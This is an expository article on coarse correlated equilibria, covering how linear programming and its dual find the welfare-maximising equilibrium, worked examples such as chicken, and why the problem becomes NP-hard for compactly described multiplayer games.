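# Choosing the Welfare-Maximising Coarse Correlated Equilibrium: Why It Is Hard, How Centralised Algorithms Do It, and Where They Stop Working

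## Games, recommendations and coarse correlated equilibrium

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a way of coordinating players who each care only about their own payoff. A trusted mediator draws a combination of actions at random from a probability distribution that all the players know, and tells each player its own action. The distribution is a CCE if no player expects to gain by rejecting the mediator's recommendation before seeing it and committing to one fixed action instead.

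A game usually has many such equilibria, and their total payoffs can differ widely, so it is useful to find the one with the highest total. How hard this is depends mostly on how the game is described. If every payoff is listed in a table, linear programming finds the best equilibrium quickly. Games with many players are rarely described this way because the table would be too large. For the compact descriptions used instead, the problem is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method that always works. Fast algorithms do exist for particular classes of games, but they run on a central computer that has a full description of the game.

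### Players, actions and joint distributions

A finite game has $n$ players. Each player $p$ chooses from a finite set of actions $A_p$, and for simplicity we assume every set has $m$ actions. An action profile $a$ is one choice of action for every player, and $A$ is the set of all $m^n$ profiles. Player $p$ receives the payoff $u_p(a)$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the welfare of a profile is the sum $w(a)=\sum_p u_p(a)$. We write $(j,a_{-p})$ for the profile in which player $p$ plays $j$ and everybody else plays as in $a$.

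A player who randomises over its own actions uses a mixed strategy. When all players do this independently, the probability of a profile is the product of the individual probabilities. A joint distribution $x$ is more general because it can put any probability $x(a)$ on each profile $a$, as long as the probabilities add up to one. For example, if two friends toss one public coin to decide whether they both go to the cinema or both go to the theatre, each of these profiles has probability one half and the mismatched profiles have probability zero. The friends cannot produce this distribution by each tossing a private coin, because the two coins would sometimes disagree.

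### Three equilibrium notions

Take a joint distribution $x$, and suppose player $p$ considers ignoring it and always playing $j$. Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, write the condition that this never pays as

$$\sum_{a\in A}\big[u_p(j,a_{-p})-u_p(a)\big]\,x(a)\;\le\;0\qquad\text{for every player } p \text{ and every action } j. \tag{1}$$

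A joint distribution that satisfies (1) is a CCE. The Nash equilibria are the CCEs that are products of independent mixed strategies.

Correlated equilibrium (CE) is a stricter notion than CCE. It has one inequality for every pair of actions, a recommended action $i$ and a replacement $j$:

$$\sum_{a_{-p}}\big[u_p(j,a_{-p})-u_p(i,a_{-p})\big]\,x(i,a_{-p})\;\le\;0\qquad\text{for every } p,\, i,\, j. \tag{2}$$

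The sum in (2) runs only over the profiles in which the mediator recommends $i$ to player $p$, which reflects what the player knows when choosing. *Correlated optimin* (2026) attributes the difference between CE and CCE to timing. Under CE a player may refuse a recommendation after hearing it, but under CCE only before. As *A Lyapunov Optimization Approach to Repeated Stochastic Games* (2013) points out, a recommendation can tell a player a lot about what the others are about to do, and under CE even a player who intends to disobey receives it. Under CCE a player who refuses gets no recommendation and must choose based only on the others' overall behaviour.

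Every Nash equilibrium is a CE, because the players' strategies are independent and so a player's own recommendation gives no information about the other players' recommendations. Every CE is a CCE, because summing the inequalities (2) over all $i$ for a fixed $j$ gives (1). Nash proved that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so every finite game also has a CE and a CCE.

CE and CCE coincide when each player has two actions, and *Small-Support Approximate Correlated Equilibria* (2013) uses this fact to build its examples. If player $p$ has only the actions $i$ and $j$, every profile in (1) where $p$ already plays $j$ contributes zero, and the remaining terms are exactly those of (2). With more actions, CE is more demanding, with $nm(m-1)$ inequalities compared with $nm$ for CCE.

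Computed or learned equilibria are seldom exact. Replacing the zero on the right of (1) with a small number $\varepsilon$ gives an $\varepsilon$-CCE, in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by committing to a fixed action. The exploitability of $x$ is the largest gain any single player can make in this way.

### A game that separates them

*Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria* (Borowski, Marden and Shamma, 2015) tests a learning rule on the following game. One player picks a row and the other picks a column. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first, and a dash means both players get nothing.

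| | L (left) | M (middle) | R (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T (top)** | – | 0, 1 | 0.85, 0.75 |
| **M (middle)** | 1, 0 | – | – |
| **B (bottom)** | 0.75, 0.85 | – | – |

The profiles (T,R) and (B,L) each have welfare 1.6, and no other profile exceeds 1. If the mediator picks between these two with a fair coin, each player's expected payoff is 0.8. A row player who refuses in advance faces L and R with equal probability, and earns 0.425 on average from always playing T, 0.5 from M and 0.375 from B. The column player's fixed actions L, M and R earn the same three amounts. Refusing therefore earns either player at least 0.3 less than following the mediator, so the coin toss is a CCE.

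It is not a CE, because a row player who hears B can infer that the column player has heard L, and playing M against L yields 1 instead of 0.75. The column player has the same incentive to deviate on hearing R.

No CE puts positive probability on the good profiles. Setting $i=\mathrm{B}$ and $j=\mathrm{M}$ in (2) for the row player gives $0.25\,x(\mathrm{B},\mathrm{L})\le 0$, because the two rows differ only in column L, so $x(\mathrm{B},\mathrm{L})=0$. Similarly, the column player's constraint for switching from R to M forces $x(\mathrm{T},\mathrm{R})=0$. The remaining profiles all have welfare at most 1, so every CE of this game does too. The bound is tight, since (M,L) is a Nash equilibrium with welfare 1. Letting players hear their recommendation before they decide whether to follow it therefore lowers the maximum welfare in this game from 1.6 to 1.

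Borowski and colleagues call a CCE efficient if no other CCE of the game has higher welfare. They present the even coin toss as the efficient CCE of this game, but some biased coin tosses are efficient too. Suppose the mediator picks (T,R) with probability $q$ and (B,L) otherwise. The row player then expects $0.75+0.1q$ and the column player $0.85-0.1q$. The row player's best fixed alternative is M or T. T never gives more than following the mediator, and M gives $1-q$, so the row player accepts as long as $q\ge 5/22$. The same calculation for the column player gives $q\le 17/22$. Every $q$ between about 0.23 and 0.77 therefore gives an efficient CCE with welfare 1.6, and these equilibria differ only in how they divide that welfare between the players.

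A CCE can narrowly fail to be a correlated equilibrium. The same paper opens with a variant of a game by Lloyd Shapley in which six of the nine profiles give one player 1 and the other a tiny penalty $-c$, and the remaining three give both players 0. Independent play has a single equilibrium, worth about 1/3 to each player. A mediator who spreads probability evenly over the six profiles raises this to about 1/2. Borowski and colleagues call this distribution a correlated equilibrium, but by (2) it is not quite one, because a row player told to play T gains $c/2$ by switching to M. It does satisfy the conditions for a CCE, by a wide margin.

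Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta (2014), in *Improving Nash by coarse correlation*, studied a class of symmetric two-player games that includes the Cournot duopoly (two firms choosing how much to produce) and the private provision of a public good. In these games no CE improves on the Nash payoffs, but some CCE strictly do, and the best CCE mixes just two action profiles, as in the table above. In other games, CE can already improve on Nash. Rudov proves in *Extreme Equilibria* that any Nash equilibrium in which three or more agents randomise can generically be improved upon by some CE, whatever the objective.

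Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, widened it to schemes that players must accept or reject beforehand, and asked in which games no such scheme can improve on a fully mixed Nash equilibrium. They used the term "correlation scheme"; the name coarse correlated equilibrium only came into use in the 2000s. James Hannan had already arrived at the inequality in 1957, as a property of repeated play.

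### Regret, and equilibrium without a mediator

Suppose the same players meet in rounds $t=1,\dots,T$ and play the profile $a^t$ in round $t$. The regret of player $p$ is the extra amount it would have earned with its best fixed action, had the others played just as they did:

$$R_p^T=\max_{j\in A_p}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_p(j,a^t_{-p})-u_p(a^t)\big].$$

A rule of play is a no-regret rule if the average regret $R_p^T/T$ has a limit no greater than zero, whatever the other players do. Hannan showed that such rules exist, and some are simple. In regret matching, due to Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, a player chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret for that action so far, ignoring actions without positive regret. Broad families of algorithms keep total regret to the order of $\sqrt{T}$ against any sequence of bounded payoffs, so average regret shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$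 (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2022, *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated Equilibria*).

The link to CCE takes a few lines. Let $\bar{x}(a)$ be the fraction of the $T$ rounds in which the players chose profile $a$. For any player $p$ and any action $j$,

$$\sum_{a\in A}\big[u_p(j,a_{-p})-u_p(a)\big]\,\bar{x}(a)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_p(j,a^t_{-p})-u_p(a^t)\big]\le\frac{R_p^T}{T}.$$

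The left-hand side is the same as in (1), so the average play $\bar{x}$ is an $\varepsilon$-CCE, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest average regret of any player (or zero, if all the regrets are negative). If every player uses a no-regret rule, $\varepsilon$ tends to zero. Anagnostides and colleagues call this result folklore.

The correlation in this argument comes from the players' shared history. No one sends recommendations, and the players may randomise independently in each round. If the two players in the table above alternate between (T,R) and (B,L), their average play is the fair coin toss between those two outcomes. After 100 rounds, each player has earned 80, while the best fixed action would have earned 50, so each player's regret is $-30$.

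### The objection from dominated actions

An action is strictly dominated if some other strategy gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. A CE never recommends such an action, because a player who heard the recommendation would switch, but a CCE can recommend only strictly dominated actions. *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (Viossat and Zapechelnyuk, 2012) gives a simple example. Two players earn 1 each for matching on A or on B, and each action has a duplicate that counts as the same action for matching but always earns $\varepsilon$ less. Suppose a mediator recommends the duplicate of A to both players half the time and the duplicate of B to both otherwise, so that each earns $1-\varepsilon$. A player who instead commits in advance to the original A avoids the loss of $\varepsilon$ but matches only half the time, and so earns 1/2. The mediator's plan is therefore a CCE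 for any positive $\varepsilon$ up to 1/2, even though every action it recommends is strictly dominated. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2022) says that rational agents "should apparently never play" such actions.

Part of the answer is that a CCE describes a prior commitment. A player commits to the whole lottery, including the bad draws, because it expects to do worse by staying out. In a game by Moulin and Vial, each player has three actions, one of them strictly dominated, and the only CE is a pure Nash equilibrium that gives each player 3. A half-and-half lottery over two other profiles gives one player 5 and the other 2, so each expects 3.5. In each of these profiles, the player who gets 2 is playing its dominated action. A player who refuses the lottery and plays a fixed action instead expects at most 2.5. The lottery is therefore a CCE, and it beats the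 only CE because each player accepts playing a dominated action half the time. The welfare gain in the earlier table has much the same source, since row B never gives a higher payoff than row M but the best outcomes require it.

*Nash versus coarse correlation* (Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta, 2020) tested whether laboratory subjects would accept a milder lottery for the same game, with equal chances of the Nash outcome and the two unequal ones, worth 10/3 to each player. The subjects rejected it and played the Nash equilibrium, but they took the same gamble when it was offered as an individual choice against a sure payoff of 3. Georgalos and colleagues attribute the refusal to risk, because accepting is wise only if the other player accepts too, and the Nash equilibrium is safer. They also consider a dislike of unequal outcomes. The result is evidence against using CCE to predict what people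 do when left to choose, but it matters much less where a contract or a system's designer can make the commitment binding.

The other part of the answer is that CCE describes the average play of learners, but the evidence on whether learners avoid strictly dominated actions is mixed. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that in two-player games, a large class of no-regret rules, including regret matching, eventually stop playing such actions. Under these rules, a player with any positive regret chooses only actions with positive regret. Once its largest regret falls below $\varepsilon$, each of these actions is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reply to the opponent's average play. A strictly dominated action falls short of the best reply by a fixed margin, so the player stops choosing it once $\varepsilon$ is smaller than that margin. Low regret alone does not guarantee this. Piliouras, Gemp and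 colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, construct no-regret algorithms under which all agents play strictly dominated strategies in every period, yet average regret vanishes at the fast rate of $1/T$. Their examples include congestion games, in which players share resources that get worse with use, and where people often cite CCE for its welfare guarantees. They chose the algorithms adversarially, so the result shows what CCE fails to rule out, and ordinary learners need not behave this way.

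Requiring an approximate CE instead would not fully solve the problem. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* cites examples in which, unless $\varepsilon$ is exponentially small, an $\varepsilon$-CE always plays actions that repeated deletion of dominated actions would remove.

### Fast, hard and succinct

Computer scientists judge an algorithm by how its running time grows with the length of its input. It runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of that length, such as its cube. For an input of length 100, a cubic algorithm needs about a million steps. An algorithm whose steps double with each extra unit of length needs about $10^{30}$, which no computer will ever finish. (Such people also call a polynomial-time algorithm "efficient"; an efficient CCE is efficient in the economist's sense of having the highest welfare.)

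The class NP consists of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is "Does this game have an action profile with welfare at least 10?" The proof is such a profile, and checking it only requires adding up the players' payoffs. Finding the profile may be far harder. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every question in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard problem on every input, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so fast algorithms may still exist for special classes of input.

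Polynomial time is defined relative to the length of the input, which can be enormous for games. With $n$ players and $m$ actions each, a full payoff table has $n\,m^n$ entries. Fifty players with two actions each have about $10^{15}$ action profiles, so their table would hold about 56 quadrillion numbers. An algorithm that is polynomial in the length of such a table may still be useless, because the table is too large to write down.

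Most large games that people study have some structure that lets them be described more briefly. In a polymatrix game, every player plays a separate small game with each other player and adds up the results. With fifty players and two actions each, describing the game takes 9,800 numbers. Barman and Ligett call a game succinct if a string of length polynomial in $n$ and $m$ specifies all the payoffs, and a polynomial-time algorithm can compute any player's payoff at any profile from that string. Congestion games are succinct, and so are graphical games, in which each player's payoff depends on a few neighbours.

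Even in a succinct game, the inequalities that define a CCE can be very long. The fifty players above face only 100 inequalities of the form (1), one for each player and action, but each inequality is a sum over a quadrillion profiles. A mediator who wants the efficient CCE has to choose a probability for every profile.

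## Finding the best equilibrium by linear programming

The mediator's problem has a simple form. If $w(x)=\sum_a w(a)\,x(a)$ is the expected welfare of a joint distribution $x$, the mediator wants to

$$\text{maximise } w(x)\ \text{ over all CCE } x. \tag{3}$$

Both $w(x)$ and the left-hand sides of the equilibrium conditions (1) are weighted sums of the unknown probabilities $x(a)$. We can therefore find a best CCE by linear programming, which maximises one weighted sum while keeping others within limits. A best CCE always exists because every finite game has a CCE and the set of CCEs includes its boundary, since the conditions are weak inequalities.

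### What adding up payoffs assumes

The objective in (3) counts a unit of payoff equally for every player. This is harmless if the payoffs are the profits of two divisions of one company, but controversial if they measure how much different people like an outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, the economist Kenneth Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", while Amartya Sen argued that a planner ranking social outcomes may be justified in using comparable measures of welfare.

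The equilibrium conditions don't require such a comparison, because each inequality in (1) involves only one player's payoffs. Doubling one player's payoffs therefore leaves the set of CCEs unchanged, but it can change which CCE has the highest total payoff. Rescaling each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1 also involves a comparison, since it treats the gap between worst and best outcome as equally important for every player.

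Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, point out that maximising the sum of payoffs is useful even where payoffs are not comparable, because the result is Pareto optimal among the equilibria. This means that no other CCE gives some player more and nobody less. Any CCE that did so would have a higher sum. Pareto optimality alone rarely picks out one equilibrium, though, and even a CCE that gives one player nearly everything can be Pareto optimal.

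Another criterion is to maximise the payoff of the worst-off player. Like the sum, it requires comparisons between players, but of their payoff levels rather than their gains and losses. It can also distinguish between equilibria with the same total payoff. In the three-by-three game above, it selects the fair coin toss over the biased ones with the same welfare, because any bias leaves one player with less than 0.8.

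In *Optimal Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Mean Field Games*, Campi, Cannerozzi and Tzouanas (2026) study a moderator who picks the best CCE by a criterion that may differ from the players' objective. They work with mean field games, in which each player reacts to the behaviour of a very large population, and they too turn the selection problem into a linear program.

### The program

Written out in full, problem (3) is

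$$\begin{aligned}\max_x\quad &\sum_{a\in A}w(a)\,x(a)\\ \text{subject to}\quad &\sum_{a\in A}\big[u_p(j,a_{-p})-u_p(a)\big]x(a)\le 0\quad\text{for every } p \text{ and } j,\\ &\sum_{a\in A}x(a)=1,\qquad x(a)\ge 0\ \text{ for every } a.\end{aligned}\tag{4}$$

There is one unknown for each of the $m^n$ action profiles. There are $nm$ incentive constraints, plus one equation that makes the probabilities add up to one. To maximise the worst-off player's payoff instead, Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games*, add an unknown $r$, require every player's expected payoff to be at least $r$, and maximise $r$. (They write this for CE, but only the incentive constraints differ.)

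Algorithms solve linear programs in time polynomial in their length, and (4) is only about $m$ times as long as the payoff table. So when the input is the full table, finding the efficient CCE takes polynomial time. In *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning*, Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024) treat this result as well known and note that it holds for any number of players and any linear objective.

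### Prices on the temptation to deviate

To prove that a CCE is the best one, we can use linear programming to find an upper bound on the welfare of all CCEs and check that this CCE reaches it. We cannot compare it with every other CCE individually, because there are usually infinitely many.

Take any CCE $x$, and choose a number $y_{pj}\ge 0$ for each player $p$ and action $j$. By (1), player $p$'s expected loss from committing to $j$ is at least zero. Adding $y_{pj}$ times that loss to the welfare, for every $p$ and $j$, therefore cannot lower it:

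$$w(x)\;\le\;\sum_{a\in A}x(a)\Big(w(a)+\sum_{p,j}y_{pj}\big[u_p(a)-u_p(j,a_{-p})\big]\Big).$$

The expression in the large brackets is the deviation-adjusted welfare of the profile $a$. The right-hand side is an average of this quantity over profiles, so it is no larger than the highest deviation-adjusted welfare of any single profile. Every choice of $y$ thus gives an upper bound on the welfare of every CCE. Looking for the lowest such bound is another linear program, called the dual of (4):

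$$\begin{aligned}\min_{y,\,t}\quad & t\\ \text{subject to}\quad & w(a)+\sum_{p,j}y_{pj}\big[u_p(a)-u_p(j,a_{-p})\big]\le t\quad\text{for every } a\in A,\\ & y_{pj}\ge 0\ \text{ for every } p \text{ and } j.\end{aligned}\tag{5}$$

By the duality theorem of linear programming, the minimum of (5) equals the maximum of (4). If the welfare of a CCE equals the bound given by a vector $y$, then both are optimal.

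Jiang and Leyton-Brown interpret the multipliers $y$ as prices. In this interpretation, the mediator may recommend any profile, but pays $y_{pj}$ for each unit that player $p$ would gain there by switching to $j$, and collects $y_{pj}$ for each unit that $p$ would lose. The bound is loose if the prices are too low, because the mediator then does best by picking a high-welfare profile that players want to abandon. It is also loose if they are too high, because the mediator then does best by collecting large payments on profiles that players have strong reasons to stick to. Solving the dual gives the prices between these extremes that minimise the bound. At the optimum, $y_{pj}$ is also the rate at which the best welfare would rise if player $p$ tolerated a small gain from committing to $j$.

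### The game of chicken

Two drivers speed towards a crossing from different streets, and each can stop or go. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden give them these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | stop | go |
|---|---|---|
| **stop** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **go** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

We leave the payoffs as whole numbers. Each driver has two actions, so CE and CCE coincide. There are two pure Nash equilibria, in which one driver goes and the other stops, each with welfare 6. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each driver stops with probability 1/2, since stopping and going then both earn 2.5. Each of the four profiles then has probability 1/4, so the expected welfare is $(8+6+6+0)/4=5$.

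A traffic light achieves the same total welfare as the pure equilibria and is fairer. It signals one driver at random to go and the other to stop, which gives each an expected payoff of 3.

To find the best CCE, let $s$ be the probability that both drivers stop, $d$ that both go, $b$ that only the column driver goes, and $c$ that only the row driver goes. A row driver who commits to going gains 1 when both would have stopped and loses 1 when only the column driver would have gone, so the constraint is $s\le b$. The matching constraint for the column driver is $s\le c$. The constraints against committing to stop are $d\le c$ for the row driver and $d\le b$ for the column driver.

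Since the four probabilities add up to one, the welfare $8s+6b+6c$ equals $6+2s-6d$. The mediator therefore wants both drivers to stop as often as possible, but $s\le b$ and $s\le c$ give $2s\le b+c\le 1-s$, so $s$ is at most 1/3. The best choice is $s=b=c=1/3$ and $d=0$, which gives welfare $6+2/3=20/3$, or 10/3 for each driver. A driver told to stop knows that the other goes with probability 1/2, and is indifferent between stopping and going.

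The dual confirms the answer without any algebra on probabilities. Only the temptation to go is a problem, so put a price $y$ on each driver's deviation to "go" and zero on the deviation to "stop". When both stop, each driver would gain 1 by going, and the deviation-adjusted welfare is $8-2y$. When one stops and the other goes, the driver who stops would lose 1 by going too, which gives $6+y$. The larger of the two is lowest where they meet, at $y=2/3$:

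| Profile | Welfare | Row driver's term | Column driver's term | Deviation-adjusted welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop, stop | 8 | −2/3 | −2/3 | 20/3 |
| stop, go | 6 | +2/3 | 0 | 20/3 |
| go, stop | 6 | 0 | +2/3 | 20/3 |
| go, go | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No entry in the last column exceeds 20/3, so no CCE can have higher welfare. The best CCE assigns zero probability to both drivers going, because any probability on that profile would bring its average deviation-adjusted welfare, and therefore its welfare, below 20/3.

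Without incentive constraints, the drivers would both stop, for a welfare of 8. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, call the highest welfare available at each level of exploitability the exploitability welfare frontier. In chicken, if each driver is willing to forgo a gain of up to $\varepsilon$, the constraints become $s\le b+\varepsilon$ and $s\le c+\varepsilon$, and the best welfare is $20/3+4\varepsilon/3$ until it reaches 8 at $\varepsilon=1$. The slope of 4/3 is the sum of the two constraints' dual variables.

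Chicken also shows that the efficient equilibrium depends on the units of the payoffs. Doubling the row driver's payoffs leaves the set of CCEs unchanged, but the one-third lottery then has a total of $20/3+10/3=10$, while the pure equilibrium in which the row driver goes has $10+1=11$ and becomes the efficient one. The switch happens once the row driver's payoffs are weighted more than 1.4 times as heavily as the column driver's.

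### How much a good choice can gain

Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012), in *On the Value of Correlation*, analyse the same game with different labels and summarise it in two ratios. The mediation value, which is the welfare of the best CE divided by that of the best Nash equilibrium, is 10/9. The enforcement value, which is the highest welfare without incentive constraints divided by that of the best CE, is 6/5.

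We can infer little about games in general from either ratio. The mediation value is at most 4/3 when two players have two actions each, but Ashlagi and colleagues show that it has no upper limit if one of them has a third action or if there is a third player. Since the best CCE is at least as good as the best CE, its gain over Nash can also be arbitrarily large.

Ashlagi and colleagues use versions of the prisoner's dilemma to prove that the enforcement value is unbounded even in two-by-two games. Suppose two players get $K$ each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $K+1$ and the other player gets nothing. Defecting always gives a player 1 more than cooperating, so the only CCE is mutual defection, with welfare 2 instead of $2K$. The dual price on each player's gain from defecting is $K-1$, which makes the deviation-adjusted welfare of all four profiles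 equal to 2. With $K=100$, players who tolerated a gain of just 0.01 from deviating could raise welfare from 2 to 3.98 by both cooperating one time in a hundred and both defecting otherwise.

A three-player example in the same paper falls between these extremes. Each player takes one of two roads. The first road gives 24 to a player who takes it alone, 12 each if two players take it, and nothing if all three do. The second always gives each player 8. The best Nash equilibrium has welfare 32. A mediator who draws uniformly from the six profiles in which the players do not all take the same road achieves expected welfare of 36, and no player gains by deviating.

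We can show that 36 is the maximum by setting the dual variable to 1/2 for each player's deviation to the first road and to 0 for each player's deviation to the second. If one player is on the first road, welfare is 40 and each of the other two would gain 4 by joining, so the adjusted value is $40-2-2=36$. If two players are on it, welfare is 32 and the third would lose 8 by joining, so the adjusted value is $32+4=36$. If nobody or everybody is on it, the adjusted value is 0.

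### Why the best Nash equilibrium is harder

Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE, so problem (3) has a larger feasible set than the problem of finding the best Nash equilibrium. It is still easier to solve, because the larger set has a simpler shape. Any mixture of two CCEs also satisfies (1), so it is a CCE too. A mixture of Nash equilibria is not always a Nash equilibrium. For example, the traffic light is an even mixture of the two pure equilibria of chicken, and the drivers cannot produce it by randomising independently. If we require independence, every probability $x(a)$ must be a product of the players' individual probabilities, and the program is no longer linear.

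Gilboa and Zemel (1989), in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, asked whether a game given by its full payoff table has an equilibrium in which every player gets at least $r$. Linear programming answers this in polynomial time for CE. They proved that the same question is NP-complete (NP-hard and itself in NP) for Nash equilibria, even with only two players, by encoding a graph problem as a game.

*Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* shows that it is also NP-hard to decide whether a symmetric two-player game has a Nash equilibrium with welfare (total payoff) at least $k$, even when $k$ is the highest welfare of any outcome in the game. Deciding whether such a game has a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium is NP-hard too. These are worst-case results, and Gilboa and Zemel left open whether typical games are easier.

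### A best equilibrium needs few profiles

By a counting argument, there is always an optimal CCE that uses at most $nm+1$ profiles, even though a CCE can spread its probability over every profile in the game.

Suppose an optimal CCE uses more than $nm+1$ profiles. The program (4) has $nm$ incentive sums and one total, so there are more probabilities to adjust than quantities to hold fixed. The mediator can therefore shift probability among the profiles already in use without changing any of those quantities. Welfare also stays the same, because otherwise the shift or its reverse would raise it, and the CCE would not be optimal. The mediator can keep shifting until some profile's probability reaches zero, drop that profile, and repeat until at most $nm+1$ remain.

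In the example with two roads, the bound allows a lottery over up to seven of the eight profiles. The mediator's lottery uses six, but three are enough. Suppose the first player always takes the first road. Half the time the other two both take the second road, and otherwise one of them, chosen by a fair coin, joins the first player. The welfare is still 36 and nobody gains by deviating, but the payoffs are now 18, 9 and 9 instead of 12 each. A mediator who also cares about the worst-off player would keep the six-profile lottery.

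A short equilibrium, one that randomises over few action profiles, is useful because a mediator can store it and draw from it quickly. But even when one is known to exist, the mediator still has to find which profiles to use. With 30 players and two actions each, some set of 61 profiles is enough, but there are about $10^{467}$ such sets. Given the right 61, a small linear program would quickly find their probabilities. Barman and Ligett conclude that the possibility of very long equilibria cannot by itself explain why the best one is hard to find.

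Finding a CE becomes harder if it must use few actions. Gilboa and Zemel prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has a CE in which each player uses at most $k$ different actions. The problem is NP-hard even for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss and equilibria are otherwise easy to compute.

### The payoff table outgrows the program

For two players with a hundred actions each, program (4) has 10,000 unknowns and 200 incentive constraints, which is routine for standard software. More players are a different matter. When everybody has two actions, each extra player adds two constraints but doubles the number of unknowns:

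| Players | Incentive constraints | Profiles (unknowns) | Payoffs in the full table | Payoffs in a polymatrix description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 10,240 | 360 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 | 1,520 |
| 30 | 60 | 1,073,741,824 | 32,212,254,720 | 3,480 |

At eight bytes each, the non-zero coefficients of the incentive constraints alone take up about 260 gigabytes with 30 players and about 350 terabytes with 40. The program can still be solved in time polynomial in the length of the table, but Papadimitriou and Roughgarden say that such problems are easy "for the wrong reason". The table is enormous even for a polymatrix game, which takes only a few thousand numbers to describe.

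A game can also be too large to write out as a payoff table because each player has too many actions to list. Sandholm (2026), in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, proves that in polytope games, where linear inequalities describe each player's options, finding a sufficiently accurate approximate CE is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium.

The dual (5) has the opposite shape. For 30 players with two actions each, it has only 61 unknowns, the 60 prices and the bound $t$, but over a billion constraints, one for each profile. We can check a proposed set of prices and a value of $t$ without listing every constraint, by finding the profile with the highest deviation-adjusted welfare and comparing that welfare with $t$. There are fast ways to do this for some classes of games, but not in general. When all the prices are zero, the check is whether any profile has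 welfare above $t$, which is already NP-hard to decide for many succinct games.

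## Why the best equilibrium is hard to compute in compactly described games

For most commonly studied classes of succinct games, a mediator can find some CCE in polynomial time, but finding the CCE with the highest welfare is NP-hard for most of the same classes. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved both results for CE, and both carry over to CCE. We start with the problem of finding any CCE, because the method that solves it stops working once we add a welfare objective.

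### The ellipsoid against hope

If we drop the welfare objective and the requirement that the probabilities add up to one from the linear program (4), we are left with finding non-negative weights $x(a)$ that satisfy the incentive constraints. Setting every weight to zero always works. Dividing the weights of any other solution by their sum gives a CCE, and multiplying them by a large enough number makes their sum as large as we like. The largest possible sum of weights is therefore infinite if the game has a CCE and zero if it has none.

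By duality, the sum is infinite exactly when no prices $y\ge 0$ satisfy

$$\sum_{p,j}y_{pj}\big[u_p(a)-u_p(j,a_{-p})\big]\le -1\qquad\text{for every } a\in A. \tag{6}$$

The left-hand side is the net payment that the mediator collects at profile $a$, with the prices interpreted as in the last section. If prices satisfied (6), the mediator would lose at least 1 at every profile.

No such prices exist. Given any $y$, let each player $p$ independently choose action $j$ with probability proportional to $y_{pj}$ (or in any way at all, if its prices are all zero), and call the resulting product distribution $x$. Player $p$'s expected payoff $u_p(x)$ is then the average of what its fixed actions would earn, weighted by the prices, so

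$$\sum_{j}y_{pj}\big[u_p(x)-u_p(j,x_{-p})\big]=0\qquad\text{for every } p. \tag{7}$$

The mediator breaks even on average, so it must avoid a loss in at least one profile, and that profile violates (6). This proves, without using Nash's theorem, that every game has a CCE. Regret matching chooses probabilities in the same way, with regrets in place of prices. For CE, each switch from an action $i$ to an action $j$ has a price, and Papadimitriou and Roughgarden use the long-run distribution of a random process that jumps from $i$ to $j$ at a rate given by that price.

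Suppose both drivers in chicken face a price of 2 on "go" and 1 on "stop". Each then goes with probability 2/3. The mediator's net payment is −4 if both stop, 3 if exactly one goes, and −2 if both go. These cases have probabilities 1/9, 4/9 and 4/9, so the average payment is zero.

The algorithm runs the ellipsoid method on (6). This is a way of solving systems with few unknowns and a huge number of inequalities, as long as some subroutine (an oracle) can produce a violated inequality for any candidate solution. It works as follows:

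1. Start with a ball in the space of prices, large enough to contain a solution of (6) if there is one.
2. Take the centre as the candidate $y$, and let the oracle compute the product distribution $x$ for these prices. Averaging the inequalities (6) with weights $x(a)$ gives one inequality that every solution would satisfy. The candidate violates it, because its left-hand side is 0 by (7).
3. Use this inequality to cut away the part of the ball that contains the centre. Enclose the rest in a smaller ellipsoid, and go back to step 2.
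4. Stop after polynomially many rounds, when the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution, and report that (6) has none.

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden call this running the ellipsoid algorithm "against hope" because we already know that (6) has no solution. We run it to collect the product distributions $x^1,\dots,x^L$ that the oracle produces along the way. Their $L$ averaged inequalities are enough to rule out every solution. By duality, some mixture of $x^1,\dots,x^L$ therefore satisfies all the incentive constraints, and a linear program with only $L$ unknowns finds the weights. To implement this equilibrium, the mediator draws one of the $L$ distributions using these weights and then draws each player's action independently from it.

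The algorithm never lists the action profiles. It uses the game only to compute the coefficients of the inequalities, which are differences between expected payoffs when the players choose independently. These are easy to compute in most succinct games. In a polymatrix game, we add up the expected payoffs of the two-player games, and in a graphical game, we enumerate the actions of a player's few neighbours. In a congestion game, dynamic programming gives the probability that exactly $r$ other players use a resource.

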